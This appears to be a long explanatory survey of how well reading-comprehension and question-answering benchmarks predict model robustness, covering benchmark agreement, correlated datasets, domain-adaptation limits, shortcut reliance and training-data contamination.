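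Without fine-tuning, pretraining data matters a great deal. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. Instead of F1 they used loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text or answer. They found that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a curve:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

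L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach on them, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model size had little or no effect, and replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba, a very different design, barely moved the curve.

The two findings are compatible. Fine-tuning on SQuAD gives every model the same final training data, which may override earlier differences between models. Models tested straight after pretraining keep those differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested general knowledge and common sense rather than questions about a passage, so their results apply only indirectly to reading comprehension.

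Even a model that is clearly above the trend on one dataset may not be above it on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on natural language inference and tested them on seven outside datasets at many points during training. For each dataset, they subtracted the score that in-distribution performance predicted, much as one does to calculate effective robustness. They then checked whether the remainders rose and fell together:

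ρ = corr(e₁, e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the remainders on two outside datasets over the course of training. If robustness were a single general property, the correlation ρ should usually be positive. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. For the same two datasets, the correlation could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another, and it was not stronger in larger models.

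Some of this inconsistency may be noise. Many models scored close to chance on several of the datasets, so their remainders could reflect little real improvement. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model, for example, scored 86.0% on one outside dataset but 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Results may also be more consistent across question-answering datasets than across inference datasets, since Awadalla and colleagues saw similar trends on most of their question-answering datasets. But most of the models that looked robust on average had no advantage on SearchQA, so question-answering results can be inconsistent too.

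## How much independent evidence do many datasets give?

Testing on many datasets is useful because a model that looks robust on one outside dataset may have no advantage on another. But if the datasets are alike, a dozen may provide little more evidence than two or three. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 32 question-answering benchmarks and found that many ranked competing methods in nearly the same order.

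### Comparing the order of methods

The study covered 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of them older networks such as BiDAF and half pretrained models such as RoBERTa. A modelling approach is a network design together with a training procedure. Liu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of each approach on each benchmark's training questions, then tested it on the same benchmark's test questions. They call the agreement between two benchmarks concurrence:

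concurrence = corr(P₁, P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the approaches' exact-match scores on the two benchmarks, and corr is a measure of correlation. One of the measures they used is Kendall's tau, which compares the approaches two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, and D is the number whose order reverses. For example, BERT-Base beats FusionNet, an older network, on SQuAD (81.5 EM to 72.9) and on NewsQA (52.6 to 49.0), but loses to it on DROP (52.6 to 57.8). This pair counts toward C for SQuAD and NewsQA, and toward D for SQuAD and DROP.

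Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. Tau is 0.87 for SQuAD and NewsQA, so 178 pairs keep their order and 12 reverse. It is 0.77 for SQuAD and DROP. Among the six human-written benchmarks in the study, tau ranges from 0.69 (Natural Questions and DROP) to 0.94 (SQuAD and QAMR). As a rough guide, the researchers count anything above 0.8 as high.

All of these tests were in distribution, so concurrence does not measure transfer. Methods rank largely the same on SQuAD and NewsQA, yet Talmor and Berant's SQuAD-trained model did much worse on NewsQA than their NewsQA-trained one.

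A benchmark can agree with SQuAD without using human-written questions. In a cloze test, a program blanks out a word in a text and the model has to supply it. One such test blanks out common nouns in passages from children's books. Its tau with SQuAD is 0.85, and it agrees with NewsQA (0.92) more closely than SQuAD does. ReCoRD, a cloze test built from news stories, agrees less well with SQuAD (0.79). It excludes every question that a strong older model answered correctly, and the disagreement comes mostly from models weaker than that one.

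The artificial bAbI stories agree poorly with the human-written benchmarks. On most of these tasks, each approach scored either almost perfectly or close to chance, so their scores gave no meaningful ranking to compare. A low tau can therefore mean that a test is too easy or too hard to separate the approaches.

To find out what makes benchmarks agree, Liu and colleagues built one from nonsense passages of 150 random words. Each question repeats the words around the answer, slightly scrambled, with some missing and others replaced by related words. A model can succeed only by matching words approximately, yet the older networks, which were not pretrained, came in much the same order as on SQuAD. For pretrained models the two benchmarks did not agree, because pretraining brought no advantage on the nonsense passages. A second artificial benchmark, made of strings of facts from the database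 Wikidata, agreed with SQuAD for both groups. Its questions often use a different name for a thing or relation than the passage does, such as "place of birth" for "birthplace".

### Large improvements and small ones

The 20 approaches range from 64.9 to 89.1 EM on SQuAD, and a wide gap between two of them is likely to appear on any reasonable test. Of the 190 pairs, 100 compare a pretrained model with an older network. The pretrained model scores higher in all 100 on SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions, and in 92 on DROP, where BERT-Base loses to eight older networks. When all 100 pairs agree between two datasets, the advantage of pretraining alone would produce a tau of about 0.53, even if the order within each group were random.

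The table gives tau for each group separately, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmarks | All 20 approaches | 10 older networks | 10 pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and NewsQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD and Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| SQuAD and DROP | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions and DROP | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Pretrained models rank in a similar order on all four benchmarks. The older networks' rankings on Natural Questions and DROP hardly match. This may be partly chance, since their scores on Natural Questions lie within 3.4 points of one another and small random differences in training could reorder them. A large improvement on one benchmark will usually also appear on a second, but a small one may well not.

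The developers of all 20 approaches had originally tested them on SQuAD, so their improvements could have been peculiar to that dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude, reassuringly, that most were not. The same result suggests that another dataset of the same kind will add little to a comparison of methods. A much smaller dataset may even be enough for such a comparison. When the researchers cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000, tau with the full benchmark was still 0.94. With 1,000 questions it was 0.77, the same as between SQuAD and DROP.

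Both readings seem right, but they concern only how methods rank. The largest ALBERT model, a variant of BERT, leads BERT-Base by 7.6 points on SQuAD and 26.0 on DROP. A dataset that leaves the ranking unchanged can still show a lot about how much a method helps, or how well a trained model transfers.

### What are 12 datasets worth?

The case for averaging over datasets assumes that their errors are unrelated. An error here is the difference between a model's score on one dataset and the quantity of interest, such as its average performance over all the sources users might bring. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that, in general, a group of dependent sources supplies as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

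The number is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the errors on K datasets all have the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of the mean error is then

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With n independent datasets it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of datasets:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Effective number for 12 datasets | Limit as datasets are added |
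|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.5, a thirteenth dataset raises the effective number by only 0.01. If each score is off by about 6 points, the mean of 12 scores is typically off by 1.7 points if they are independent and by 4.4 points at r = 0.5. Adding one dataset whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help far more than adding ten similar ones.

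Correlated errors are also hard to detect, because an error shared by all the datasets raises or lowers every gain together and so doesn't affect the spread used to calculate the standard error. The standard error of 1.0 for D-Net's average gain on the 12 MRQA datasets assumes independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of r = 0.5, it would be about 3.7. The MRQA datasets could easily share an error. Every question has an answer that appears word for word in the passage, so if a system is bad at recognising unanswerable questions, all 12 scores will overstate its usefulness to people who ask such questions.

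The tau that Liu and colleagues measured describes agreement between benchmark scores, whereas r is the correlation between their errors. Two benchmarks may agree because both are accurate or because they share the same errors. If both were perfect, tau would be 1 and there would be no errors to correlate. Using 0.87 as r in the formula would therefore be a mistake. Estimating r would require knowing the true value that each score is meant to measure.

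*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured redundancy among the six benchmark scores that the Open LLM Leaderboard used to rank 4,576 language models. Effective dimensionality is 1 if all the scores rise and fall together and 6 if they vary equally and independently. For the leaderboard, it was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so a plain average counts nearly the same information twice. Still, the model with the best average ranked only 441st in mathematics. Scores on different subjects can also be redundant. Those on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include biology and economics, had an effective dimensionality of just 1.1.

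*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar measure to several collections of benchmarks, one with 12 members, and gets values between 2.9 and 4.8 for leading models. This measure differs from the effective number discussed earlier. It would be 3.2 for 12 benchmarks whose scores all correlated at 0.5, whereas the effective number for 12 errors with the same correlation would be 1.8. Low dimensionality may also be harmless, for example if all the benchmarks accurately measured the one ability a user cares about.

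### No failures in 1,500 questions

If a model answers 1,500 questions from one MRQA dataset and gets them all right, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.2% of such questions. A model with failure rate p would get all 1,500 right with probability (1 − p)^1500, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.2%.

After n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that such a trial cannot show that the drug never causes it. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The same concern applies to reading-comprehension tests, because a scorer that checks only the answer will count a lucky guess as a success.

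The 0.2% limit holds only for questions drawn at random from the same source. For new sources, the limit depends on how many datasets the model has passed. If a model did acceptably well on 12 independently sampled datasets, then by the same calculation it could still fail on up to 22% of all datasets. If those 12 count as only 1.8 independent ones, the limit rises to roughly 80%. The 80% figure is only illustrative, because the formula for the effective number was derived for averages rather than for passes and failures.

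### Why guarantees need assumptions

If the tested datasets are a random sample, their results can support conclusions about untested ones. Otherwise, those conclusions require some other assumption about how the datasets are related. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that sees labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from a second, and must label the second set correctly.

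One example from Ben-David and colleagues uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training examples occupy the odd-numbered positions and all have the label 0, while the target examples occupy the even-numbered positions. The two sources look almost the same because any stretch of the line contains about as many points from each. But the target labels might all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner sees the same data in either case. Whatever rule it chooses, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Ben-David and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every learning algorithm and any amount of data.

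Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target does not solve the problem. The researchers describe two tasks with the same training data and unlabelled target data. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

A common assumption in this field is covariate shift. It allows the frequency of different inputs to change between the training source Q and the target source P, but requires the correct labels to follow the same rule in both. For every input x and label y,

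P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The points on the line satisfy this assumption because no point occurs in both sources, so none can have conflicting labels. The assumption is therefore too weak to guarantee success. It also adds little for reading comprehension, because two datasets rarely contain the same question about the same passage.

A guarantee is possible if two other conditions both hold. The learner chooses from a limited set of rules. Those rules must be largely unable to tell the two sources' inputs apart, and at least one of them must work well on both sources. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither condition is enough alone, even with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

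Language researchers seldom state such assumptions. According to Kaushik and colleagues, these researchers usually assume that covariate shift holds and that each question has one right answer, though neither is true in general.

For question answering, the covariate shift assumption fails when two datasets would give different reference answers to the same question about the same passage. This can happen with QAMR, whose workers wrote questions about single sentences that Liu and colleagues later joined back into passages. They give the example "Bill lived in California in 1920. Bill lived in Washington in 1921." If a worker who saw only the first sentence asked where Bill lived, the reference answer would be "California". A worker who saw both sentences might answer "Washington" or reject the question as ambiguous. Such cases were rare in QAMR, but datasets can also differ in how many words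 their answers include, which affects exact match on many more questions.

### Equal scores, different models

The earlier examples concern one model and an unfamiliar source, but a related problem arises in choosing between several models that did equally well on every available test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equal in-distribution scores. Such models may behave very differently outside that distribution.

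The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI, the natural language inference dataset. The 100 models differed only in random choices, such as their starting values and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on MNLI's main test set was between 83.4% and 84.4%. The researchers then ran stress tests, each aimed at one weakness. One of these tests, HANS, contains items in which the words shared by the two sentences are a misleading cue. Other tests add spelling mistakes or empty phrases such as "and true is true".

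On most of the stress tests, the models' scores varied far more than on MNLI. MNLI accuracy only weakly predicted which models would do well, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.43. Scores on the stress tests also correlated weakly with one another, except on some tests that probed the same weakness. Correlations between HANS and the other tests ranged only from about −0.1 to 0.2. So models that did equally well on both MNLI and HANS could still differ widely in how well they handle spelling mistakes.

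The differences among the 100 models show that the training data did not fully determine how far a model relies on shortcuts, and that chance played a part. A stress-test result therefore describes one trained copy, and a claim about a method requires testing several.

These weak correlations are compatible with the high concurrence among question-answering benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared methods up to 24 points apart on SQuAD, while D'Amour and colleagues used tests designed to expose specific faults, and compared copies of one method that were within a point of each other. Sha and Zhao report a similar contrast on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5, largely because bigger models did better on both. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Two benchmarks can therefore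 rank a broad range of models similarly but give different rankings for the few that a user is choosing between.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers build stress tests around the requirements of a particular use instead of relying only on standard benchmarks. For a system that answers questions about medicines, such a test might check whether its answer changes when a leaflet says "do not take" instead of "take".

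### Have real shifts been more regular?

The impossibility results describe the worst case. In their proof, Ben-David and colleagues choose the target's labels to defeat a given learning algorithm. Outside adversarial data collection, nobody builds reading-comprehension datasets that way. People write the questions in a shared language and mostly agree on the answers, so a new dataset is unlikely to reverse what a model has learned.

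The evidence from question answering supports this reply. SQuAD scores closely predicted scores on the SQuADShifts sets, and most of Awadalla and colleagues' fine-tuned models followed one trend. Their six copies of RoBERTa-Large had nearly the same effective robustness, whereas the 100 BERT copies had very different stress-test scores. The stability across the RoBERTa-Large copies is useful to someone interested in average performance, although an average over 15 datasets may hide differences that a test aimed at one weakness would reveal.

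Results for natural language inference are more mixed. Boglioni and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often did well on several outside datasets, and that each dataset had at least one model that did well on it. But every model did poorly on at least one dataset.

The regular trends come from a limited sample of shifts. In the question-answering studies, the passages were in English and nearly always contained the answer, and even there the trend was less regular on SearchQA and DROP. In medical imaging, accuracy at familiar hospitals did not predict accuracy at a new one. Past trends are therefore a good basis for predicting a model's score on another set of news articles with SQuAD-style questions, but a much weaker one for predicting how it will handle questions about legal contracts from people who have not read them.

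## Can a model score well on many datasets and still rely on shortcuts?

A model may do well on unfamiliar news stories because it reads them properly, or because a shortcut it learned from SQuAD also works on news stories. Suppose choosing the phrase nearest to the question's words gives the right answer to 80% of the questions in a dataset. Model A relies on this shortcut and gets 95% of those questions right, but only 50% of the rest. Model B gets 85% right in both groups. Overall, A scores 86% and B scores 85%. On a dataset where the shortcut works only half the time, A would drop to 72.5% while B stayed at 85%. An average over many datasets will reveal A's reliance on the shortcut only if the shortcut fails often enough on some of them.

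Štefánik and colleagues tested whether commonly used datasets expose models like A. They ranked ten question-answering models by their scores on five outside datasets, then by how much the models relied on five known shortcuts. The two rankings largely agreed on three of the datasets, but agreed little or not at all on the other two.

### Measuring reliance on one shortcut

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut. It compares the model's accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut probably works with its accuracy on questions where the shortcut probably fails.

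One shortcut is to choose an answer close to the question's words. For each of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set, a program counts the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word. If the passage says "The mill burned down in 1912" and the question is "When did the mill burn down?", only one word separates "down" from "1912". Mikula and colleagues split the questions at seven words because, of the cut-offs they tried, it produced the largest gap in BERT-Base's accuracy between the two groups. The harder group contained 1,651 questions.

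The program then draws 800 questions at random from each group, scores the model on them, and repeats this 100 times. Suppose a model gets 83% of the near questions right and 69% of the far ones. Its scores on the samples will mostly lie between 80.4 and 85.6 for the near group, and between 65.8 and 72.2 for the far group. The measure takes the gap between the two ranges:

reliance = 80.4 − 72.2 = 8.2 points

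This is well below the plain 14-point difference because the measure allows for chance. If the ranges overlap, the measured reliance is zero. BERT-Base's actual figure for this shortcut is 8.6 points. Štefánik and colleagues express the gap as a relative drop in accuracy, which would be about 10% in this example.

The table shows the five shortcuts they used, with Mikula and colleagues' results in points of exact match. Both models were fine-tuned on SQuAD.

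| Shortcut | What the program counts | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer length | Words in the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Keyword match | Similarity between the question's words and the answer's, with rare words counting more | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Entity match | Names or places in the passage that fit the type of question, such as people for "who" | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
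| Shared words | Words that the question and passage have in common | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The human scores come from scoring SQuAD's crowdworkers against one another. They show how much of a gap might arise because one group of questions is harder. People do almost equally well whether the answer is near the question's words or far from them, so BERT-Base's 8.6-point gap probably reflects reliance on word distance.

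On long answers, however, people's scores drop even more than the two models' do, presumably because people disagree about where a long answer starts and stops. Most of the models' drop may therefore have nothing to do with a shortcut. This matters for the 2025 study because answer length makes up about half of the models' total measured reliance on shortcuts.

### Which datasets expose it

Five of the ten models were among the most downloaded for question answering on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Štefánik and colleagues trained the other five. They ranked all ten by exact match on each dataset and compared each ranking with a ranking by average reliance on the five shortcuts. The last column of the table, counted from the published ranks, shows how many of the 45 pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite orders.

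| Models ranked by their score on | Kendall's tau with the shortcut ranking | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 |
| Average of the datasets | 0.76 | 5 |

A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but the published ranks yield the lower figures. The paper also cites Jia and Liang as the source of AdversarialQA, although its link leads to the questions that Bartolo and colleagues' workers wrote against live models. The scores confirm that the study used the linked questions. One of the downloaded models, *roberta-base-squad2*, got 29.7 EM in the study. Its Hugging Face model card lists 29.5 on Bartolo and colleagues' dataset and 78.6 on Jia and Liang's AddOneSent.

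With ten models, one reversed pair changes tau by about 0.04, so the differences among the top four datasets mean very little. The low figures for SearchQA and Natural Questions are more informative, because two unrelated rankings of ten models would typically have a tau within about 0.25 of zero. There is therefore no good evidence that scores on either dataset track reliance on shortcuts.

High agreement doesn't prove that a dataset exposes shortcuts, either. A generally better model tends to score higher on every dataset and lose less on hard questions, which makes its measured reliance on shortcuts smaller. SQuAD's tau of 0.70 fits this explanation, since nearly all the shortcuts were first identified in models that did well on SQuAD. The tau may also be slightly inflated because the SQuAD scores and the reliance figures come from the same questions.

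The agreement also varies by shortcut. Model rankings on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SQuAD all match the ranking for word distance well, with taus from 0.72 to 0.82, but their taus with the ranking for answer length are between 0.09 and 0.29. For Natural Questions, the answer-length tau is −0.47, so models that scored higher on that dataset tended to lose more on long answers.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format explains why SearchQA and Natural Questions did so badly. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search snippets, and those in Natural Questions contain references. A model's score may depend largely on how well it handles these features. The researchers did not test this by removing the markers and references.

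Someone choosing a model mostly cares which one ranks first. ELECTRA-Large relied least on the shortcuts, with an average drop of 3.6%. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average drop was 4.7%. That is 29% more than ELECTRA-Large's according to the published scores, though the paper's text gives 23%. DeBERTa-Large, with an average drop of 4.1%, ranked first on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. ELECTRA-Large ranked first on SearchQA, although SearchQA scores were a poor guide to how much the other models relied on shortcuts.

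The 29% is less serious than it sounds, because the difference is about one percentage point of accuracy and more than three quarters of it comes from answer length, a weakness people share. Long answers may also be harder for T5 to reproduce exactly because it writes its answers instead of selecting a span.

The models' training differed too. The paper describes all ten as trained only on SQuAD, but the names of the five downloaded models show that their developers trained them on SQuAD 2.0. Those five can decline to answer, which could affect their scores on some datasets more than on others.

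### How training and test sets share shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether other datasets contain SQuAD's shortcuts by training a separate copy of RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and using SQuAD's questions to measure how much each copy relied on the shortcuts. If a copy that was never trained on SQuAD still does worse on questions where the shortcuts fail, it probably learned them from its own training data.

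The copy trained on SQuAD had an average drop of 3.2%. The drops were similar after training on Natural Questions (3.2%), NewsQA (3.1%) and AdversarialQA (2.8%), but about five times as large after training on TriviaQA (15.3%) or SearchQA (16.2%). The model apparently learns some of the same shortcuts from all of these datasets.

Mikula and colleagues had run a similar experiment on four of the datasets, and their figures show where the large drop for TriviaQA comes from. The table again gives reliance in points of exact match on SQuAD.

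| RoBERTa-Large trained on | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword match | Entity match | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

About three quarters of the TriviaQA copy's extra reliance on shortcuts comes from answer length. Quiz answers are usually short, so this copy has probably learned to give short answers. It scored only 21.3 EM on SQuAD's longer answers. If it answers "monsoon trough" when the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", it gets no credit even though it found the right place in the passage. Its reliance on the other four shortcuts combined is about twice the SQuAD copy's. Training on TriviaQA seems to encourage shortcuts, but "five times as much" exaggerates how much worse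 the model is at reading comprehension.

The copy trained on Natural Questions relied less on word distance than the SQuAD copy did, and much more on entity match. Models trained on different datasets can therefore rely on the same shortcut to different degrees. Of the three outside datasets, only AdversarialQA lowered reliance on every shortcut where the SQuAD copy's gap was larger than people's. This is some evidence for collecting data adversarially, although Kaushik and colleagues found that training on such data often lowers scores on ordinary datasets.

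A model can rely on these shortcuts without having been trained on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues also tested T0, which was trained on many other tasks but not on SQuAD. Its reliance averaged 5.1 points over seven shortcuts, more than that of any model they had fine-tuned on SQuAD. Flan-T5-Large, whose 1,800 or so training tasks included SQuAD, averaged 2.3, almost the same as people (2.2).

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) provides separate evidence that datasets have shortcuts in common. It compares three shortcuts: the answer's position in the passage, words that match the question, and phrases of the right type. For each, the paper selects training questions on which only that shortcut works, then estimates how many bits are needed to convey the answers to someone who has the passages and questions. Fewer bits mean the shortcut is easier to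 learn. Position was the easiest to learn on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

Mikula and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable reliance on position in any model they fine-tuned on SQuAD. The two results are compatible. A model may quickly learn to look in one part of the passage if the answer is always there, but the answers to ordinary SQuAD training questions appear in many places.

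In the 2025 results, TriviaQA was one of the worst datasets to train on but had the highest tau as a test. A habit of giving short answers may explain part of this. Training on TriviaQA encourages the habit, but when TriviaQA is the test, the habit barely lowers a model's score, so scores depend on other abilities. Štefánik and colleagues looked at dataset size, passage length and format, and found that none of them reliably explained which datasets produce shortcut-prone models.

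### What happens when shortcuts are removed

If outside scores reflected reliance on shortcuts, reducing that reliance should raise them. Mikula and colleagues tried three ways of doing so on BERT-Base, treating six shortcuts one at a time:

- Resampling repeats training questions from the less common group, such as those with distant answers, until both groups are equally large.
- LearnedMixin first trains a second network to exploit the shortcut. It then combines the two networks' predictions during training, so the main model gains little from answers that the shortcut already provides.
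- Confidence regularization trains the model to copy an ordinary BERT model's predictions, but with lower confidence on questions that the shortcut-exploiting network finds easy.

The table gives each method's average reliance on the shortcut it was meant to remove, and the average change in F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Method | Reliance, in points | Change in outside F1 |
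|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.7 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | +2.3 |

LearnedMixin reduced reliance on shortcuts the most but scored worst on the outside datasets, while confidence regularization scored best despite hardly changing reliance. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularization against the word-distance shortcut, the model's reliance on it rose from 8.6 to 9.7 points, yet its F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5. A researcher who looked only at the Natural Questions score would have wrongly concluded that the method had reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

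The researchers suggest that shared shortcuts explain such cases, since a model can keep using a shortcut and still do well on any dataset where the shortcut works. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because making a model less confident might help on new datasets for reasons unrelated to these six shortcuts.

LearnedMixin's losses may also have another cause, since removing a gap that people also have may just damage a model. The method cut the answer-length gap from 12.5 points to 0.9, compared with 13.6 for people. Exact match on long answers rose only from 69.0 to 70.4, so the gap closed mainly because the model got worse at short ones. Its F1 on Natural Questions also fell by 19.7. Mikula and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the harder group beside every gap, and regard reductions as meaningful only down to the human level.

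Reducing one shortcut also tended to increase reliance on others. The increases averaged between 0.3 and 0.6 points where each method had reduced its target the most. These differences are small and come from single training runs. The researchers also tuned LearnedMixin and confidence regularization only on the word-distance shortcut. Both methods had their best outside scores on that shortcut, so better tuning might have helped with the others.

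Scores on outside datasets tracked shortcut reliance more closely when Mikula and colleagues compared different pretrained models. From BERT-Base to RoBERTa-Large, average reliance on seven shortcuts fell from 4.0 to 2.8 points, while average F1 on the three outside datasets rose from 47.9 to 58.3. T5-Large was the exception, with the highest outside average (61.3) but slightly more reliance than RoBERTa-Large. A higher outside score is therefore weak evidence that a generally stronger model relies less on shortcuts, and much weaker evidence when someone has changed a model's training to remove a shortcut.

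### Is averaging still worthwhile?

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that averaging over many datasets need not be better than choosing one good dataset. Ranking models by the average gave a tau of 0.76 with the shortcut ranking, compared with 0.81 for TriviaQA alone. But that comparison favours TriviaQA, because nobody knew beforehand that it would do best. Someone who picked one of the five outside datasets at random would get a tau of 0.53 on average, and a nearly useless ranking two times in five. The average also put the least shortcut-reliant model first, which only one of the five datasets did.

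The average's advantage over an ordinary SQuAD score is less certain. The published average includes SQuAD itself, and averaging the published scores for only the five outside datasets gives a tau of 0.72, practically the same as SQuAD's 0.70. On this evidence, averaging protects against a bad choice of outside dataset but is little better than the in-distribution test at revealing shortcuts.

Adding datasets would not help much if they share SQuAD's shortcuts or if their scores depend on odd formatting. Averaging only TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA gives a tau of 0.81, no higher than TriviaQA alone, and knowing to keep those three would require having already measured the shortcuts.

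Averaging can also hide a failure within a single dataset. Over a whole out-of-distribution test set, models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually do better, and researchers often take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of examples on which those models do worse. Their search method, OODSelect, found coherent groups where the usual pattern does not hold, even in widely used benchmarks.

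Any search for examples that good models get wrong will find some, including examples that are merely difficult. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a shortcut. The study did not cover question answering. Miller and colleagues found a close link between SQuAD scores and scores on new text, but they measured it across whole test sets, so it may not hold for some groups of questions.

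A search of this kind could complement the shortcut measure, which detects only shortcuts that researchers have already described. Štefánik and colleagues considered seven and found five that mattered for most of their models. They measured all of them on SQuAD. A model with a low average might therefore still rely on an unknown shortcut, or on one that works only in legal contracts or medical leaflets.

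## What can these tests say about today's large language models?

Developers train today's large language models on huge collections of web text. These include Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, and often copies of the test sets. A model may therefore have been trained on the test items, a problem called contamination. A high score on SQuAD could then partly reflect memorization, and a high score on SQuADShifts or the MRQA datasets may not show that the model handled anything new.

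### How much of SQuAD have models already seen?

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine for very large text collections, which its developers used to look for items from 24 benchmarks. The program cuts each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

η = (strings that occur in the collection) / (all strings)

An item counts as "dirty" if η is at least 80%. For reading-comprehension datasets, the program searches for the passage but not the question or answer. The table gives the share of dirty passages in samples from SQuAD and from CoQA, whose questions form a conversation about a passage.

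| Text collection | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| A web crawl from early 2025 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| The next web crawl | 33.0% | 8.8% |

The SQuAD figure rises from 2.7% to 33.0% between two successive crawls, so checking one crawl reveals little about a model trained on many. The search also requires an exact match, so it misses passages that Wikipedia's editors have since changed.

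OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2.0, DROP and QuAC as potentially contaminated. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer.

This distinction matters because a reading-comprehension test gives the model the passage, so having seen the passage in training may help a little, but having seen the answer could make reading unnecessary. Researchers estimate the benefit of overlap with the training data by comparing a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items that appear free of overlap. Meta did this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 96% of the items overlapped with the training data, and the estimated gain was about four points. On Natural Questions, 52% overlapped,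 with virtually no gain. SQuAD showed a lot of overlap under a loose definition, but no gain.

These estimates are rough. The BoolQ figure depends on the 4% of items that looked clean, which may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to contamination. For SQuAD, Meta's researchers could not tell whether contamination was harmless or whether their method, which looks for shared runs of eight words, was unsuitable. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared several detection methods and found that none worked best for every dataset and model. It also found substantial contamination of TriviaQA in both training collections it examined.

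Overlap counts can be too high or too low. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-written training text, reports that a search of the collection for benchmark items found 190 matches with SQuAD, all of them false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, warns that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

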